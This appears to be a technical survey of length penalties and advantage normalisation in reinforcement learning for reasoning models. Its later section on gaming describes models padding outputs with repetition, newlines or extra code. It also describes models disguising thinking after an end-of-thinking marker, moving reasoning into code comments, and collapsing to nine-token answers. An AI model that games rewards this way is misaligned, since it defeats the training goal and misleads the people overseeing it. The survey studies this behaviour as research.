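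The rule reduces the penalty on hard problems less than it seems to, because most attempts at them are wrong and wrong answers receive the full penalty. If one attempt in eight succeeds and all the attempts end at 16,000 tokens, the average deduction is 0.89, compared with 1 under the fixed penalty. The rule has a larger effect on the gap between right and wrong answers. At that length, a right answer scores 0.875 and a wrong one −1, whereas the fixed penalty gives 0 and −1. The rule therefore reinforces long correct solutions much more strongly.

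It is also unclear how much of the shortening came from the penalty. The penalty does not apply below 14,000 tokens, so it does not directly reward cutting an MMLU-Pro answer from 3,500 tokens to 1,900. Either penalizing longer answers also led the model to shorten these, or reinforcement learning shortened them for other reasons.

### Composer 2's concave penalty

Cursor wanted its coding agent to be quick on simple requests and to keep working on hard ones. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives the penalty that it subtracts as

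C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x measures effort, and k and q set the shape of the curve. Effort is a weighted sum of six quantities: thinking tokens, tokens in tool calls, tokens in tool outputs, tokens in the final message, the number of tool calls and the number of turns. If an agent prints a huge log, the log adds to its effort even though the agent did not write it. Reading five files in one turn counts as less effort than reading them over five turns. This fits Cursor's observation that the model learned to make several tool calls in parallel.

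With q = 0 the formula reduces to C(x) = x, a constant price per unit. When q is above 0, each further unit costs less than the one before. The price of the next unit is (1 + kx)^(−q). With k = 1 and q = 0.5, chosen here for easy arithmetic, the penalty becomes 2 × (√(1 + x) − 1):

| Effort so far | Total penalty | Price of the next unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.33 |
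| 99 | 18 | 0.1 |
| 120 | 20 | 0.09 |

The first 3 units add 2 to the penalty, and so do the 21 units from 99 to 120. Training compares attempts at the same task, so only the differences between their penalties matter. Using 8 units instead of 3 on an easy task adds 2 to the penalty, while using 104 instead of 99 on a long task adds only 0.49. A constant penalty of 1 per unit would add 5 in both cases. An extra test run that takes five units is therefore much more likely to raise the total reward on the long task.

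Each unit of effort removed lowers the penalty most on easy tasks, but halving the effort lowers it more on hard tasks. Halving the effort from 8 to 4 lowers the penalty by 1.5, while halving it from 120 to 60 lowers it by 6.4. The second reduction is about four times the first because the penalty is curved, whereas a constant penalty per unit would make it 15 times the first.

Unlike the difficulty-aware rules, this penalty needs no estimate of the success rate. It treats effort already spent as a sign of difficulty, which can be wrong. For example, if an agent wastes 99 units on a simple bug, wasting more adds little to the penalty. Cursor describes the effect on the agent's behaviour but gives no token counts or success rates for training with and without the penalty.

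### Should wrong answers pay for length?

| Design | Length compared with | Do wrong answers lose reward for length? |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi k1.5 | Shortest and longest in the group | Yes, in the longer half of the range |
| Arora and Zanette | Average right answer in the group | No |
| L1-Exact, INTELLECT-2 | Exact length in the prompt | Yes |
| L1-Max | Maximum length in the prompt | No |
| LASER | Fixed target | No |
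| Apriel-Reasoner | Band below the limit | Yes, in full |

If every attempt at a problem fails and the rule penalises wrong answers for length, the attempts' rewards differ only by length, so the update trains the model to give shorter wrong answers. This saves computing time but discourages the long searches that might eventually succeed. If wrong answers are exempt from the penalty, the failed attempts all receive the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) notes evidence that exempting wrong answers can make training more stable, and calls the reason an open question.

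A long correct answer can still get a negative advantage even when wrong answers are exempt from the length penalty. Tan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization*, prevent this by raising any such negative advantage to the smallest positive advantage in the group. They also stop wrong answers from getting a positive advantage. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes another method, DRPO, which uses length only to divide credit among the correct answers, so each keeps a positive signal.

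Other safeguards tie the length penalty directly to accuracy. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes one that turns the penalty off when a batch's accuracy drops and another that adjusts the penalty's weight as accuracy changes.

### Does the optimiser matter more than the penalty?

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *DLER* that researchers should be improving the training algorithm rather than the length penalty. Their Nvidia project uses the simplest penalty, a reward of 0 for any answer over 4,000 tokens. It changes the algorithm to divide advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of each group. It also raises the upper clipping limit and discards groups whose answers all get the same reward, both techniques taken from *DAPO*.

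Each change addresses a problem that truncation causes or worsens. At the start of training, all 16 answers scored 0 for nearly half of the prompts, mostly because they were too long. Later, all 16 were right for about 40% of prompts, and these easy prompts pushed the model towards answers of about 2,000 tokens, half the limit. Discarding both kinds of prompt let answer length recover after its initial fall. The higher clipping limit mattered because ordinary clipping often restricted increases in the probability of words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which start new lines of reasoning.

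On a 7-billion-parameter model, the full recipe cut the average answer from 7,747 tokens to 2,405, while accuracy on the 2024 AIME went from 55.4% to 55.6%. The project then combined the recipe with four penalties: truncation, a cosine-shaped penalty, L1-Max and LASER. Each gave a different balance between accuracy and length, and none was better on both. Truncation needed the least compute to train with because it stops long answers early.

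Results from the LASER paper support the claim about the optimiser. The paper also truncated answers at about 4,000 tokens, with the same 1.5-billion-parameter starting model and training problems as DLER, but it used ordinary GRPO. AIME accuracy fell from 28.9% to 19.2%, whereas with the DLER recipe it rose from 29.8% to 34.4%. The two projects differ in other settings too, but their penalties were nearly the same, so the penalty is hard to credit for the final gap of 15 points.

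The stronger claim, that the form of the penalty only moves a model along a fixed trade-off between length and accuracy, is less secure and rests on one 7-billion-parameter model and three maths tests. The Apriel-Reasoner runs already used a higher upper clipping limit and discarded uniform groups, yet changing only the penalty still raised LiveCodeBench accuracy by 3.1 points for 6% more tokens. But on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, gains of 0.9 and 1.7 points took about 28% more tokens, which looks more like a trade-off.

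### Where accuracy falls

Training for brevity seems to cost little or nothing when the starting model is weak, and more when it is strong. The LASER and DLER results show the same pattern on the 2024 AIME:

| Starting model | Method | AIME accuracy | AIME tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distilled 1.5B | LASER-D | 28.9% → 34.2% | 15,956 → 5,750 |
| DeepSeek distilled 1.5B | DLER | 29.8% → 34.4% | 16,916 → 3,551 |
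| DeepSeek distilled 7B | LASER-D | 53.1% → 58.3% | 13,414 → 5,379 |
| DeepSeek distilled 7B | DLER | 55.4% → 55.6% | 13,241 → 3,230 |
| Nvidia Nemotron 8B | DLER | 66.4% → 63.5% | 9,899 → 3,867 |
| DeepSeek distilled 32B | LASER-DE, a variant of LASER-D | 71.7% → 70.8% | 10,335 → 6,785 |

The distilled models had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning themselves. The smaller ones had much to gain from it, and this gain can hide any accuracy lost by shortening the reasoning. Both papers suggest that their public training problems were too easy to improve the stronger models. For Nemotron, the DLER project recovered the lost accuracy by scaling down the largest changes from training and adding only those to the original model. AIME accuracy returned to 66.7%, but the answers grew from 3,867 tokens to 5,013.

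Tan and colleagues compare their reward with training that has no length penalty. Their reward penalises correct answers that are longer than the average correct answer, and the penalty grows with the number of correct attempts. Being one standard deviation longer than average lowers the reward by 0.16 when all eight attempts are correct, and by 0.07 when only two are. They also give less credit to reasoning that continues after the model has found the right answer.

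| 7-billion-parameter model | 2024 AIME | 2025 AIME | MATH-500 | Average tokens, four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.6% | 39.8% | 92.8% | 7,591 |
| Plain GRPO | 55.0% | 42.0% | 93.4% | 7,263 |
| Their method | 52.7% | 39.2% | 94.4% | 4,656 |

The method scored 3.1 points higher than the starting model on the 2024 AIME. Compared with plain GRPO, it scored 2.3 points lower on that test and 2.8 points lower on the 2025 AIME, but a point higher on the easier MATH-500. The tests cut answers off at 16,000 tokens, which lowers the scores of models that write more, so the true loss of accuracy on hard problems may be larger.

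Too strong a length penalty can make answers shorter than the model needs, and *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) reports that accuracy then collapses. That minimum length depends on the model and the problem, so a penalty weight that preserves accuracy in one run may not do so in another.

DeepSeek included a length penalty in the reward for reasoning and agent tasks when it trained V3.2, and weakened that penalty for an experimental version, V3.2-Speciale. According to DeepSeek's December 2025 report, Speciale scored 96.0% on the 2025 AIME with about 23,000 tokens per answer, while the standard version scored 93.1% with about 16,000. DeepSeek also trained Speciale only on reasoning data and added material on mathematical proofs, so the weaker penalty may not account for the whole difference.

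## Why can a small penalty dominate training?

The effect of a length penalty depends on its size and on how the training algorithm turns rewards into advantages. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. When every answer in a group is correct, only the penalty makes the rewards differ, and the division magnifies even small differences.

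Suppose a model answers a problem correctly four times, and each answer earns 1 minus a penalty of 0.001 per 1,000 tokens:

| Tokens | Reward | Difference from the mean | Advantage after division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.998 | 0.003 | 1.34 |
| 4,000 | 0.996 | 0.001 | 0.45 |
| 6,000 | 0.994 | −0.001 | −0.45 |
| 8,000 | 0.992 | −0.003 | −1.34 |

The standard deviation is about 0.0022, so dividing by it multiplies each difference by almost 450. In a group with two right answers, two wrong ones and no penalty, the right answers have an advantage of 1 and the wrong ones −1. Training therefore discourages the correct 8,000-token answer more strongly than it would discourage a wrong answer in the mixed group. A penalty ten times smaller would give the same advantages, because the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor.

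The same penalty has little effect in a group that contains both correct and wrong answers. If the 4,000- and 6,000-token answers were wrong and earned 0, the two correct answers would get advantages of 1.006 and 0.994. The penalty's overall influence therefore depends on the share of groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, estimate this share at 44% with eight answers per problem, based on recorded success rates on 215,608 maths problems. These groups provide no training signal without a penalty, but a penalty that applies to every answer could make nearly all of them provide a full-strength signal about length.

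Discarding uniform groups prevents this only if the filter is based on correctness. *DAPO* still divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, but it drops every group whose answers are all right or all wrong, even if the soft length penalty gives those answers different rewards. A filter that drops only groups with identical rewards would keep groups whose rewards differ only because of the penalty.

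The division matters much less when rewards are only 0 or 1. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a study of models that recommend products, calculates that the scaling factor varies by a factor of at most 1.51 across groups of eight that contain both rewards. But when the reward is the share of 40 people who named an item, an item named by one person can get the same advantage as an item named by all 40. One run with such fractional rewards diverged after about 850 steps. Another, with a different model and a control on length, trained normally, so the paper treats the calculation as a worst case.

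### Dropping the division

Without the division, each advantage in the example is the reward minus the group mean, and the largest is 0.003. In a group where half the answers are right, a right answer gets an advantage of 0.5, so the penalty keeps the small weight its designer gave it.

Cursor dropped the division for this reason. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* warns that small differences in behaviour get "massively upweighted" when every rollout in a group is equally correct. Cursor also rewards coding style and communication, so the division could have magnified those minor terms as well as length.

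*CWM* (2025), the report on Meta's open model for coding research, gives a different reason. Rewards vary little on problems that the model almost always or almost never solves, so dividing by their standard deviation gives those problems extra weight. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) had identified this difficulty bias and proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), an algorithm without it. By Bay and Yearick's formula, a problem with one right answer in eight gets 66% of the weight of a problem with four right answers if the division is kept, and 44% if it is removed.

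For Mellum 2, Kojic and colleagues followed Dr. GRPO and compared each rollout's reward with the average reward of the others in its group. In a group of four, this raises the largest advantage in the example from 0.003 to 0.004 and changes nothing else.

For plain right-or-wrong rewards, the choice between Dr. GRPO and standard GRPO seems to matter little. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tested Dr. GRPO at the billion-parameter scale on school-level maths. It scored 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, against 52.6% for standard GRPO, a gain no larger than the variation between runs.

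Dropping the division can also leave a useful minor reward too weak. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to call software tools, with a reward of 0 or 1 for format and one between −3 and 3 for correctness. Averaged over five runs, the share of correctly formatted outputs rose from 4.7% to 76.3% with standard GRPO, but ended at 0% with GRPO without the division. They see the 0% result as a sign of unstable training. Another likely cause is that the division had been magnifying the format reward in groups whose answers were equally correct, as it magnifies the length penalty in the example.

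### Normalising each reward separately

Liu and colleagues propose normalising each reward within its group before adding them together:

advantage = w₁ × normalised correctness + w₂ × normalised length reward

The weights w₁ and w₂ set the importance of each part, and a final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch. GDPO is meant to preserve distinctions that GRPO loses. With two rollouts and two yes-or-no rewards, GRPO gives the same advantages whether the better rollout wins on one reward or on both, while GDPO gives twice the advantage for winning on both as for winning on one.

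This does not by itself solve the problem in the opening example. All four answers are correct, so the correctness part is zero, and the length part is again 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. With equal weights, separate normalisation also makes the penalty powerful in mixed groups, where GRPO had kept it small. Here the two longer answers are right and the two shorter ones wrong, and the last two columns leave out the batch rescaling:

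| Answer | Correctness part | Length part | Total if w₂ = 1 | Total if w₂ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, 2,000 tokens | −1 | 1.34 | 0.34 | −0.87 |
| Wrong, 4,000 tokens | −1 | 0.45 | −0.55 | −0.96 |
| Right, 6,000 tokens | 1 | −0.45 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Right, 8,000 tokens | 1 | −1.34 | −0.34 | 0.87 |

With equal weights, training encourages a short wrong answer and discourages a long right one. The size of the original penalty, 0.001, no longer matters because normalisation cancels it, so under GDPO the weights must control the effect of length. This is still an improvement, because a weight of 0.1 limits that effect in every group, including the all-correct one, where the largest advantage falls to 0.13.

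In practice, adjusting the reward weights gave poor control over answer length. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Lowering the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-length answers on AIME by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only at 0.25. They attribute the weak effect to the length reward being much easier to earn than the correctness reward. In a similar run with a smaller model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps while correctness fell.

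Paying the length reward only for correct answers worked better:

| Training of the 7-billion-parameter model | AIME 2024 accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the unconditional length reward, GDPO lost less accuracy than GRPO but still ended below the untrained model. The same happened with the two other models tested. Making the length reward conditional raised GDPO's accuracy by 4.6 points, more than the 2.9 points gained by switching from GRPO to GDPO with the unconditional reward.

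Other evidence on separate normalisation is mixed. In *Two is better than one* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on two separately normalised rewards kept its peak accuracy, while one trained on their plain sum peaked early and declined. *What Broke & Why* lists four failed variants of GDPO, none of which beat a simpler method that made the minor rewards conditional on correctness. It attributes the first failure to dilution, because correctness was only one of five separately normalised rewards in that run. Another variant ran out of memory, so the list is weak evidence against GDPO itself.

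### Wrong answers and the length baseline

Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, identify two more faults in a common rule, under which a right answer of L tokens earns 1 − γL and a wrong one earns 0. If a share ρ of the group is right and those answers average M tokens, subtracting the group's mean reward gives a right answer the advantage

(1 − ρ) − γ(L − ρM)

The formula compares L with ρM instead of M. Suppose two of four answers are right, with 4,000 and 6,000 tokens, and γ is 0.00005. The right answers average 5,000 tokens, but the formula uses half of that, 2,500, because only half the answers are right. It therefore deducts 0.075 from the 4,000-token answer, even though that answer is shorter than the average right answer. Peng and colleagues call this a diluted baseline, because the wrong answers contribute no length and so lower the baseline.

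Dilution lowers the advantages of the two correct answers to 0.425 and 0.325, but the gap between them stays at 0.1. Dividing by the standard deviation largely reverses this drop, raising the advantages to 1.13 and 0.86. Their average is then about 1, as it would be without a penalty. Dilution therefore matters mainly for algorithms that omit this division.

They also object that a fixed γ reduces the reward most on problems that need long answers, so it can suppress necessary reasoning on hard problems while leaving padding on easy ones.

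Their remedy, DDCA, computes separate advantages for correctness and length. Like Arora and Zanette's penalty, it compares the lengths of correct answers only with each other and gives wrong answers no length term. It then multiplies the length part by the share of correct answers in the group, as Apriel-Reasoner does, to reduce the pressure to be brief on hard problems. With a length weight of 0.2, one of the values tested, the four answers in the opening example would get advantages of about 0.08, 0.03, −0.03 and −0.08.

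Peng and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 2,470 competition problems. Average tokens are in brackets:

| Training | GSM8K (school-level) | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% (1,683) | 85.0% (4,662) | 21.9% (12,158) |
| No length penalty | 85.1% (1,921) | 86.1% (4,166) | 25.0% (11,202) |
| GRPO with a plain penalty | 76.1% (421) | 84.3% (3,069) | 23.3% (10,160) |
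| DDCA | 85.0% (1,211) | 86.2% (3,248) | 26.5% (9,616) |

DDCA used fewer tokens than training without a penalty on every test, and its accuracy was higher or at most 0.1 points lower. On a stronger starting model, it shortened GSM8K answers by 60% with no loss of accuracy, but AIME accuracy fell from 31.1% to 29.8%.

The results only partly fit the two proposed faults. The plain penalty did the most damage on the easiest test, where the theory predicts it should be too weak. The opening example explains this better, because all-correct groups are most common on easy problems. When Peng and colleagues removed the separate length baseline from DDCA, answers became longer, although a diluted baseline is supposed to punish length too harshly. Removing the adjustment for difficulty lowered AIME accuracy from 26.5% to 21.9%, which supports their second point, though AIME is a small test.

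### The length bias in GRPO's loss

GRPO can favour some lengths over others even without a length penalty. In its original form, it averages the loss over each rollout's tokens before averaging over rollouts, which divides the advantage by the rollout's length. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, each token of a 1,000-token answer receives −0.001, while each token of a 10,000-token answer receives only −0.0001. Training therefore discourages wrong answers less per token when they are longer, and encourages right answers more per token when they are shorter.

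*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that this bias may explain some of the growth in answer length that researchers had taken as a sign of better reasoning. In its experiments on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, answers trained with GRPO kept getting longer after the reward had almost stopped rising. Dr. GRPO, which divides by a constant instead of each rollout's length, limited this growth and made wrong answers substantially shorter on the tests. Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation, so the comparison does not isolate the length bias. The paper found the same division by length in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's published formula does not include it.

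Dividing by length can make a model less accurate on average. In *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates*, Schwab (2026) describes a model that succeeds in 100 steps 80% of the time, succeeds in one step 10% of the time, and fails after 100 steps 10% of the time. The update favours the one-step success so heavily that the long success loses probability, some of which goes to failure. In this example, accuracy falls only if the long success takes more than about 33 times as many steps as the short one. Schwab's analysis covers training with one rollout per prompt, and in one of his simulations length-normalised training recovered from an early loss and overtook the alternative.

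*DAPO* uses a token-level loss, which averages over all the tokens in a group. If two right answers have 1,000 and 4,000 tokens and two wrong ones have 5,000 and 10,000, each of the 20,000 tokens gets the same weight. *DAPO* argues that this change helps the model learn more from good long reasoning and properly penalises long repetitive or meaningless text. It reports that the change made training more stable and the growth in length healthier, but added little to the AIME score.

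The token-level divisor still varies, so a token in a group of long answers counts for less than one in a group of short answers. *CWM* instead divides by a fixed 131,072, the maximum number of tokens in a rollout, which gives tokens the same weight in every group.

Equal weight per token creates an imbalance when failures run longer than successes, as Meta found they tended to. In the group above, with rewards of 1 and −1, the plain average reward is 0, so 15,000 tokens get an advantage of −1 and only 5,000 get 1. *CWM* therefore weights the average by length:

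(5,000 × 1 + 15,000 × (−1)) / 20,000 = −0.5

The right answers now get an advantage of 1.5 and the wrong ones −0.5, so the positive and negative contributions each total 7,500 and cancel. Schwab notes that, with equal token weights, subtracting any baseline that depends only on the prompt leaves the average update unchanged. *CWM*'s baseline also depends on the lengths of the sampled rollouts, so this result does not strictly apply to it.

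## How do models game rewards on length?

A program can count tokens, but the count does not show whether they contain useful reasoning. A model can therefore earn a reward for long outputs by repeating itself or adding filler. If the reward favours short outputs, the model can move its reasoning somewhere the rule does not restrict, or stop reasoning altogether.

### Paying for length

Some developers reward long outputs, hoping for more thorough reasoning. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) rewarded length only for wrong answers. They had first trained Llama and Qwen models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with a reward for correctness alone. The reasoning grew past the 16,000-token limit, and training accuracy fell, at some points to almost zero.

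Their cosine reward was meant to steady this growth. It follows half a cosine wave from one chosen value, r₀, at zero length to another, r₁, at the maximum length:

reward = r₁ + ½ × (r₀ − r₁) × (1 + cos(πL / Lmax))

Right and wrong answers have separate pairs of reward values, and an answer that reaches the length limit gets a fixed penalty. A right answer always gets a higher reward than a wrong one. The reward for right answers shrinks as they get longer, which saves computation. The penalty for wrong answers also shrinks with length, which encourages the model to keep thinking about problems it is likely to get wrong.

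Suppose right answers earn 1 at zero length and 0.5 at a limit of 16,000 tokens, while wrong ones earn −1 and −0.5:

| Length in tokens | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.927 | −0.927 |
| 8,000 | 0.750 | −0.750 |
| 12,000 | 0.573 | −0.573 |

Padding an answer from 4,000 tokens to 12,000 lowers the reward by 0.354 if the answer is right and raises it by 0.354 if the answer is wrong. With these values, padding raises the expected reward on any problem that the model has less than a 50% chance of solving.

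The cosine reward made length and accuracy more stable, and test scores improved. With enough training, however, the Llama model began repeating itself to lengthen its reasoning on hard questions. The word "alternatively", which Yeo and colleagues counted as a sign of trying another approach, became rarer. As expected from the arithmetic, the pressure towards long outputs was greater when training accuracy was low.

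They responded by penalizing repeated n-grams, sequences of n tokens that have already appeared in the output. The penalty worked best when applied directly to the repeated tokens. This was possible because they trained with PPO, which, unlike basic GRPO, can use a separate reward for each token. With the penalty, the model scored higher on tests and wrote less. But this kind of penalty applies only to exact repetition, so a model could still pad its output by rephrasing.

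How often a model writes "alternatively" is an imperfect measure of how well it reasons. In another experiment, Yeo and colleagues lowered the discount factor on the correctness reward, so credit went mainly to the tokens just before the answer. The model then switched approaches more often, but it gave up on each one too quickly and its test scores fell.

When they reversed the slope for right answers, so that longer ones earned more, length grew explosively. A simpler rule from other researchers has the same property:

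reward = L / Lmax + correctness

Correctness is scored as 1 or 0, so a wrong answer that fills the length limit earns as much as a correct answer with almost no length. When Xin and colleagues reproduced this rule, 52.9% of outputs were truncated by step 54 and accuracy dropped severely.

Their own length reward rises from 0 for an empty answer to 1 at half the length limit, then falls to −1 at the limit. They added it to the format reward, again without checking whether answers were right. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model, the combined reward gave an average accuracy of 56.8% on three tests, compared with 51.6% for the format reward alone. Moving the peak to the limit made outputs grow until they reached it. Moving the peak to a tenth of the limit made outputs shrink throughout training, and accuracy rose briefly before declining. Even with the peak at half the limit, the model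 sometimes repeated phrases on hard problems or kept changing approach without reaching a solution.

*Chart-RVR* (2025), on models that answer questions about charts, reports that a reward for longer reasoning led to cruder padding. Models filled the space with newlines or repeated text, usually early in training, and this could cause a collapse from which they never recovered. The revised rule gives half the length reward from 100 tokens and the full reward above a higher threshold, beyond which extra tokens add nothing. It gives no length reward if the output contains more than five newlines in a row.

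### When a judge favours longer outputs

A reward can favour length without containing a length term. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes a model that names emotions in its own words. The scoring rule ignored synonyms, so extra words carried no penalty and raised the chance of matching the reference. The model produced long lists of emotion words, which were slower to generate and harder to read. The fix was to multiply the score by a penalty based on the number of emotion words in the answer and in the reference.

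*The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, reports a similar problem with web pages. Tests cannot determine whether a page looks good, so a language model scores it against a checklist averaging about 26 items per task. When the judges were given only source code and screenshots, the policy wrote more and more CSS and JavaScript, the code that controls a page's appearance and behaviour, because the extra code earned higher scores.

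Qwen's alternative is an interactive judge, which tests the page in a real browser. A planner lists actions to try, such as clicking a button or filling in a form. A program carries them out and records what happens, and a judge model scores frames from the recording. Training with this judge kept output length stable and gave higher test scores than training with the static judges. Qwen attributes the difference to rewarding the page's behaviour instead of its source code. But the interactive judge also receives the source code, so the comparison shows only that adding observed behaviour helps.

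On 671 tasks, the static judge's ranking of eight models had a correlation of between 0.81 and 0.91 with the human ranking, but the judge agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons. Agreement on individual comparisons is more relevant to training than the commonly used ranking correlation, because reinforcement learning depends on comparing individual outputs.

Reward models for open-ended requests also tend to favour long answers. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on a mixture of such requests and problems with checkable answers. The model's answers to the open-ended requests quickly grew longer, while its separate thinking section stayed about the same length.

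One training setup used two length penalties. The first depends on the length of the answer minus the length of the thinking. It starts when the answer is 512 tokens longer than the thinking and reaches its maximum at a difference of 2,048 tokens. The second penalises any answer over 1,024 tokens. With both penalties, the thinking and the answers grew longer together, and the answers were shorter than without the penalties.

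A model can partly avoid this penalty by padding its thinking, because longer thinking allows a longer answer. When Zeng and colleagues trained only on open-ended requests, with the penalty still in place, the thinking and the answers both lengthened sharply after about 50 steps, and the researchers stopped the run at around step 150. The growth stayed gradual when they included maths and science problems.

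### Reasoning that moves elsewhere

The simplest way to exploit a reward for brevity is to give a short wrong answer. *HMPO* (2026) cites this risk as the reason for giving its length bonus only to correct answers. A model that needs to reason to get the answer right can instead put its reasoning where the reward doesn't measure length.

In an early run, the Instruct variant of Mellum 2 began to reason inside its answers, repeatedly writing "wait". The correctness reward alone could explain this, since working through a maths problem makes a right answer more likely.

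Kojic and colleagues responded by counting trigger words such as "wait", "actually" and "hmm", and reducing the reward for correct answers in three steps as the count rose. They applied this penalty only to tasks where such words do not belong in the output. Near the end of training, the average maths rollout contained 7.3 trigger words without the penalty and 0.6 with it.

The rate per 1,000 characters fell less, from 0.75 to 0.21. Together, these figures suggest the average rollout shrank from roughly 9,700 characters to 2,900, so the model probably dropped much of the reasoning along with the words that mark it. The word count cannot confirm this, because a model could learn to reason without using those words.

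The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes how, during training, Composer 2 began leaving long chains of thought in code comments and using only the terminal, ignoring its other tools. Cursor adds behaviour rewards when it sees such habits. Comments still add to Composer 2's length penalty, because the agent writes them through tool calls, which also count as effort. Moving reasoning into comments would lower the penalty only if tokens in tool calls had a smaller weight than thinking tokens.

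Neither company shows that a length penalty was the cause. JetBrains compares runs with and without the penalty on trigger words, but does not do the same for its penalty on overlong outputs. Cursor does not link the comments to its length penalty.

The evidence is clearer for hybrid reasoning models, which can either think first or answer at once, because their reward pays directly for skipping the thinking. Gan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking*, describe a rule with these rewards:

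| Mode | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 1 | 0 |
| Non-thinking | 2 | −1 |

The software classifies an output as non-thinking if it opens with the marker that ends a thinking section. A model can therefore write the marker first and then think at length anyway. If thinking gives it a 90% chance of success, it earns an average reward of 0.9 in thinking mode, but 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.7 if it writes the marker first.

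Gan and colleagues tested AutoThink, an earlier hybrid model, after its first stage of training, which had no safeguard against reasoning at length in non-thinking mode. On the 2024 AIME, its answers averaged 11,976 tokens in thinking mode and 10,845 in non-thinking mode.

A single token limit for all non-thinking answers works only partly, because a limit high enough for a plain solution to a hard problem leaves room for a full chain of thought on an easy one. Gan and colleagues therefore set a separate limit for each question, at twice the average length of the final solutions the model writes after thinking about that question. A non-thinking answer over the limit gets a reward of −2, even if it is correct.

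On five maths tests, models trained this way used about half as many tokens as before training and were more accurate. Disguised thinking appeared in fewer than 10% of non-thinking answers on every test. The method assumes that the final solutions contain no extra reasoning. A model that moved some of its thinking into them would raise its limit.

### A collapse to nine tokens

Reasoning can disappear even when the reward has no length term. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 to predict which of two research ideas had scored better on a benchmark. The reward was 3 for a correct prediction and −3 for a wrong one, plus or minus up to 1 for format.

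After about 23,000 steps, the outputs suddenly became much longer and the reward fell sharply. Output length then dropped to nine tokens and stayed there, while the reward recovered to its earlier level. By then, the model wrote only enough to satisfy the format rule and state its choice.

The model lost no reward from the collapse, because the task does not require written reasoning. A copy of the model fine-tuned to give only its choice was right 77.1% of the time, more often than any version trained to reason. The burst of long outputs may have triggered the collapse, since a nine-token output never reaches the length limit.

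Mule and colleagues tried to restore the reasoning by penalising outputs of fewer than 600 characters and strengthening the penalty for drifting from the original model, but the model just repeated three or four sentences before its prediction. Fine-tuning on a small set of written explanations before reinforcement learning worked better. The model then kept producing coherent reasoning when trained with DAPO, but with Dr. GRPO its reasoning shrank again, often to superficial claims such as that one idea was more recent, even though the descriptions contained no dates.

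*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) reports a more gradual decline. When the reward depended only on the final label, explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some had no real content. This task also has only two possible answers, so a model may gain little reward by explaining its choice.

### Does length pressure make reasoning harder to follow?

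A length penalty could make written reasoning harder to read or remove steps a reader needs, but there is little evidence of either. JetBrains counted trigger words, the content-moderation study measured length, and Mule and colleagues inspected examples. None of these methods tests whether a reader can follow the reasoning or whether a necessary step is missing. The collapse to nine tokens and the shrinking moderation explanations also happened without a penalty on long outputs, so they are not evidence of what such a penalty does.

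Length penalties could make outputs easier or harder to read. DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning without a length penalty, and *AffectGPT-RL* added length penalties partly because long outputs were hard to read.

A model can leave out explanatory steps and still give the right answer, so test accuracy cannot show whether a length penalty makes its reasoning harder to verify. Researchers could test this directly by training the same model with and without a length penalty, then comparing how often a reader can verify the answer from the reasoning alone. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* used a similar measure to study correctness rewards.

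## Can similarity to a known fix replace running the tests?

People have already written fixes for millions of software bugs. GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, keeps a public record of merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a project's maintainers accepted. Many of them mention the issue they resolve. The issue can serve as a training problem, and the merged change, called the oracle patch, as a known answer.

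Rewarding a model for passing tests takes much more preparation than comparing its fix with a known one. A developer has to rebuild the project as it stood before the fix, with the right versions of the software it depends on, and the project needs tests that fail before the fix and pass afterwards. For *CWM*, Meta automated much of this work and built more than 35,000 runnable copies of repositories, but ended up with only 12,600 issues for reinforcement learning.

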